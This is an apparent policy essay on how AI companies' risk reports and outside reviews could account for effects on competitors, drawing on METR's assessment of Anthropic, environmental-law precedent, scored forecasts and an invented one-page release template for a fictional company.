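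METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this multiple ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speedup to AI.

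METR produced this range with roughly half a year of one person's work, even though nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have improved without AI's help. Estimating how Anthropic's releases affect OpenAI would be harder, because a reviewer would need access to both companies.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR about what the missing evidence shows.

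The August risk report shows why that access matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. The public statement was defensible, but "about 2" would have been more informative, especially since Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at double the normal rate of progress. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The assessment may or may not have influenced the announcement.

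Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions as a condition of it. He also suggests that Congress subpoena the full findings. A subpoena could give legislators the evidence without giving it to competitors, if nobody leaked it.

Reviewers who need a company's permission may hesitate to offend it. A reader of Shlegeris's post compared their position to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Shlegeris shared the concern but wrote that losing official relationships with AI developers wouldn't threaten Redwood's existence. He also described a dilemma for reviewers when a company withholds information. If they use their best guess, a company with something bad to hide benefits from staying silent, but if they assume the worst, the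 company can dismiss them as uninformed. When a company gives no range for induced risk, a reviewer could publish a wide one and invite the company to narrow it with evidence.

### Who may review Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive a risk report only after the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. An outside reviewer may therefore be the first person to judge the report who has no part in the company's strategy.

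Anthropic must arrange a full outside review when a report covers models above its threshold for automating AI research and is also "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at any time. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the research threshold, so its next risk report may well require a review.

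Reviewers need expertise in dangerous capabilities and can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships there. They also shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for revenue, and the Trust has to approve the choice. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to publish comments on the evidence, the reasoning, any disagreements and the redactions within 30 days.

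Anthropic's policy requires at least one reviewer to see each section, so a full review would include the section on how Anthropic may be speeding up other developers. But the policy doesn't require reviewers to check whether Anthropic has estimated its effect on rivals. Anthropic also commissions a yearly review, which covers whether it followed its procedures but not whether its conclusions were right.

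An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. If auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they will not fault a framework that ignores competitors. Legislators or regulators could change this by requiring auditors to report whether the company estimated its influence on others and how accurate its earlier estimates were.

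### Conditional estimates and scored forecasts

An independent assessor can still leave out induced risk, so what the assessment must contain also matters. The simplest requirement is to estimate what competitors will probably do if the company releases its model now, and what they will probably do if it waits. US analysts wrote conditional estimates of this kind about North Vietnam. The company should include every option its leaders are seriously considering, so that they can't choose one that was left out and call the estimates irrelevant. Each report should also compare total risk with the same fixed baseline, which would reveal a gradual rise.

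The company can then score the forecasts, commonly with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result. The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the company gives a 70 percent chance that a competitor will launch within 60 days. If the competitor does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it doesn't, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

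A government agency can score forecasts from real intelligence work. In 2014, the psychologist David Mandel and the former analyst Alan Barnes published scores for 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The scores showed that the analysts distinguished well between what would and wouldn't happen and were, if anything, too cautious, which their managers could not have known otherwise.

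Scores take time to become meaningful. If events with a 70 percent forecast happen 70 percent of the time, the forecaster's average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50 percent. A company that made one forecast in each risk report would need many years to show any skill. If it made ten, it would have 20 to 40 results a year. An outsider would also need to choose some of the questions, because otherwise the company's staff could improve their scores by predicting things that everyone already expects.

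### A duty to state indirect effects

US environmental law has the longest record with a duty of this kind. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Regulations from 1978 required agencies to include indirect effects, which come later or farther away but are still reasonably foreseeable. For example, a new highway may lead developers to build houses and shops near its exits, much as one AI company's actions may lead a competitor to build a model.

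The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions but does not forbid unwise ones. Opponents can sue over missing analysis, which has led many agencies to change their projects, but also to write very long documents to protect themselves in court. According to a White House count in 2020, agencies took about four and a half years on average to complete a full environmental impact statement, and the final versions averaged over 600 pages.

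In May 2025, the Supreme Court narrowed the duty in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would connect Utah's oil-producing Uinta Basin to the national network. The federal board that approved the railway had written a study of about 3,600 pages, which a lower court found inadequate because it did not fully analyze the extra drilling the railway might cause or the distant refining of the oil. All eight justices who took part disagreed with the lower court. The majority held that the board didn't have to study the effects of other projects separate in time or place, and that judges should largely defer to agencies about how far a study should extend.

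If a court applied the majority's reasoning to AI, a company could treat a competitor's model as a separate project and leave it out of its risk assessment. Three justices reasoned more narrowly that the board could ignore the drilling and refining because the law didn't allow it to reject the railway on those grounds. An AI company would find that argument harder to use, because nothing prevents it from delaying a release out of concern about how competitors will respond.

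The ruling interprets one environmental statute and doesn't apply to AI companies, but it suggests that a general duty to consider "indirect effects" would leave courts to decide how far the analysis must go. Legislators could avoid years of litigation by listing the effects companies must assess, such as changes in competitors' release dates and copying of the model, and by limiting the analysis to a few pages and the following twelve months.

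### A one-page template

Suppose an invented company, Northlake, is deciding whether to release a model with strong hacking abilities on March 1 or wait until June 1. Its staff estimate that the earlier release would directly add 4 in 100,000 to the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack over the next year. The board has set a limit of 10 in 100,000 for the total increase. The page might look like this, with all effects per 100,000:

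| Actor | Expected response to a March release | Likelihood | Effect on risk | What would show the estimate wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closest competitor | Launches in mid-May instead of mid-June, with shorter safety tests | 40% (20 to 60) | +5 if it happens, +2 expected | It launches in mid-June or later, or reports normal testing |
| Developer of open models | Copies the model's abilities and releases them three months sooner | 50% (30 to 70) | +10 if it happens, +5 expected | Its next model improves no faster in hacking than in other areas |
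| Criminal groups | Try techniques described in Northlake's published tests, using other models | 20% (10 to 40) | +5 if it happens, +1 expected | Investigators find no use of those techniques by September |
| Software makers | Use early access to repair flaws sooner | 60% (40 to 80) | −5 if it happens, −3 expected | Repairs take as long as they did after earlier releases |
| Governments | Require stronger tests from all developers | 10% (5 to 20) | −10 if it happens, −1 expected | No government proposes such a rule by September |

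The expected induced risk is 2 + 5 + 1 − 3 − 1 = 4, which brings the total to 8. The total is 2.5 if every likelihood is at the favorable end of its range and 13.5 if every likelihood is at the unfavorable end. The release passes on the central estimate but not across the whole range.

The open-model developer contributes the most to this uncertainty, so Northlake's staff consider it first. They estimate that stricter account checks would cut the chance of successful copying to 20 percent, with a range of 10 to 30. The expected total then falls to 5, and the least favorable total to 9.5, which is under the limit. Northlake can release in March if it introduces the checks first. If the staff had assessed only direct risk, they would have found a total of 4, and the company would have had no reason to introduce the checks.

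All these numbers are guesses, and the effects on risk are harder to check than the responses. An outside reviewer can at least use the last column in September to see which guesses about behavior were poor.

### Objections

Antitrust law is a small obstacle if a company relies on public information and makes its own decision. In December 2024, US regulators withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, so companies have less official advice than before. If an estimate needs competitors' confidential plans, a regulator or auditor should collect them and return only the combined result.

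Leaks are harder to prevent. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. With ten readers, it would be about 1 percent. But a wide readership makes it harder for managers to suppress an unwelcome estimate. A company could show the conclusions and ranges to many people and limit the details of how rivals might benefit to a few.

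These remedies are most likely to fail by becoming a formality. A company can meet a vague requirement with a standard paragraph, and a detailed requirement with hundreds of pages that nobody uses. Environmental impact statements are an example, since agencies seldom check afterward whether the predictions came true. When the ecologist Ralf Buckley tested predictions from Australian statements in 1991, he found an average accuracy of 44 percent. A short form with dated, numerical predictions that are scored later is harder to fill in mechanically, but staff could still choose convenient numbers if nobody with authority acts on the results.

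A company could also use the analysis to excuse racing, by arguing that its competitors will go ahead whatever it does. A company that assumes competitors won't respond to a pause should have to use the same assumption when it claims that they copy its safety practices. Marshall's net assessment office studied Soviet reactions to help the United States compete, and an AI company could use similar knowledge about a rival to exhaust it or time a release to hurt it.

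Regulators could go further and let companies count only harmful responses toward their limit. This would remove the temptation to invent reassuring responses, but it would also block some releases that make the world safer on balance. Under this rule, Northlake's original plan would score 4 + 8 = 12 and fail, although its best estimate was 8. With the account checks, it would score 9 and pass.
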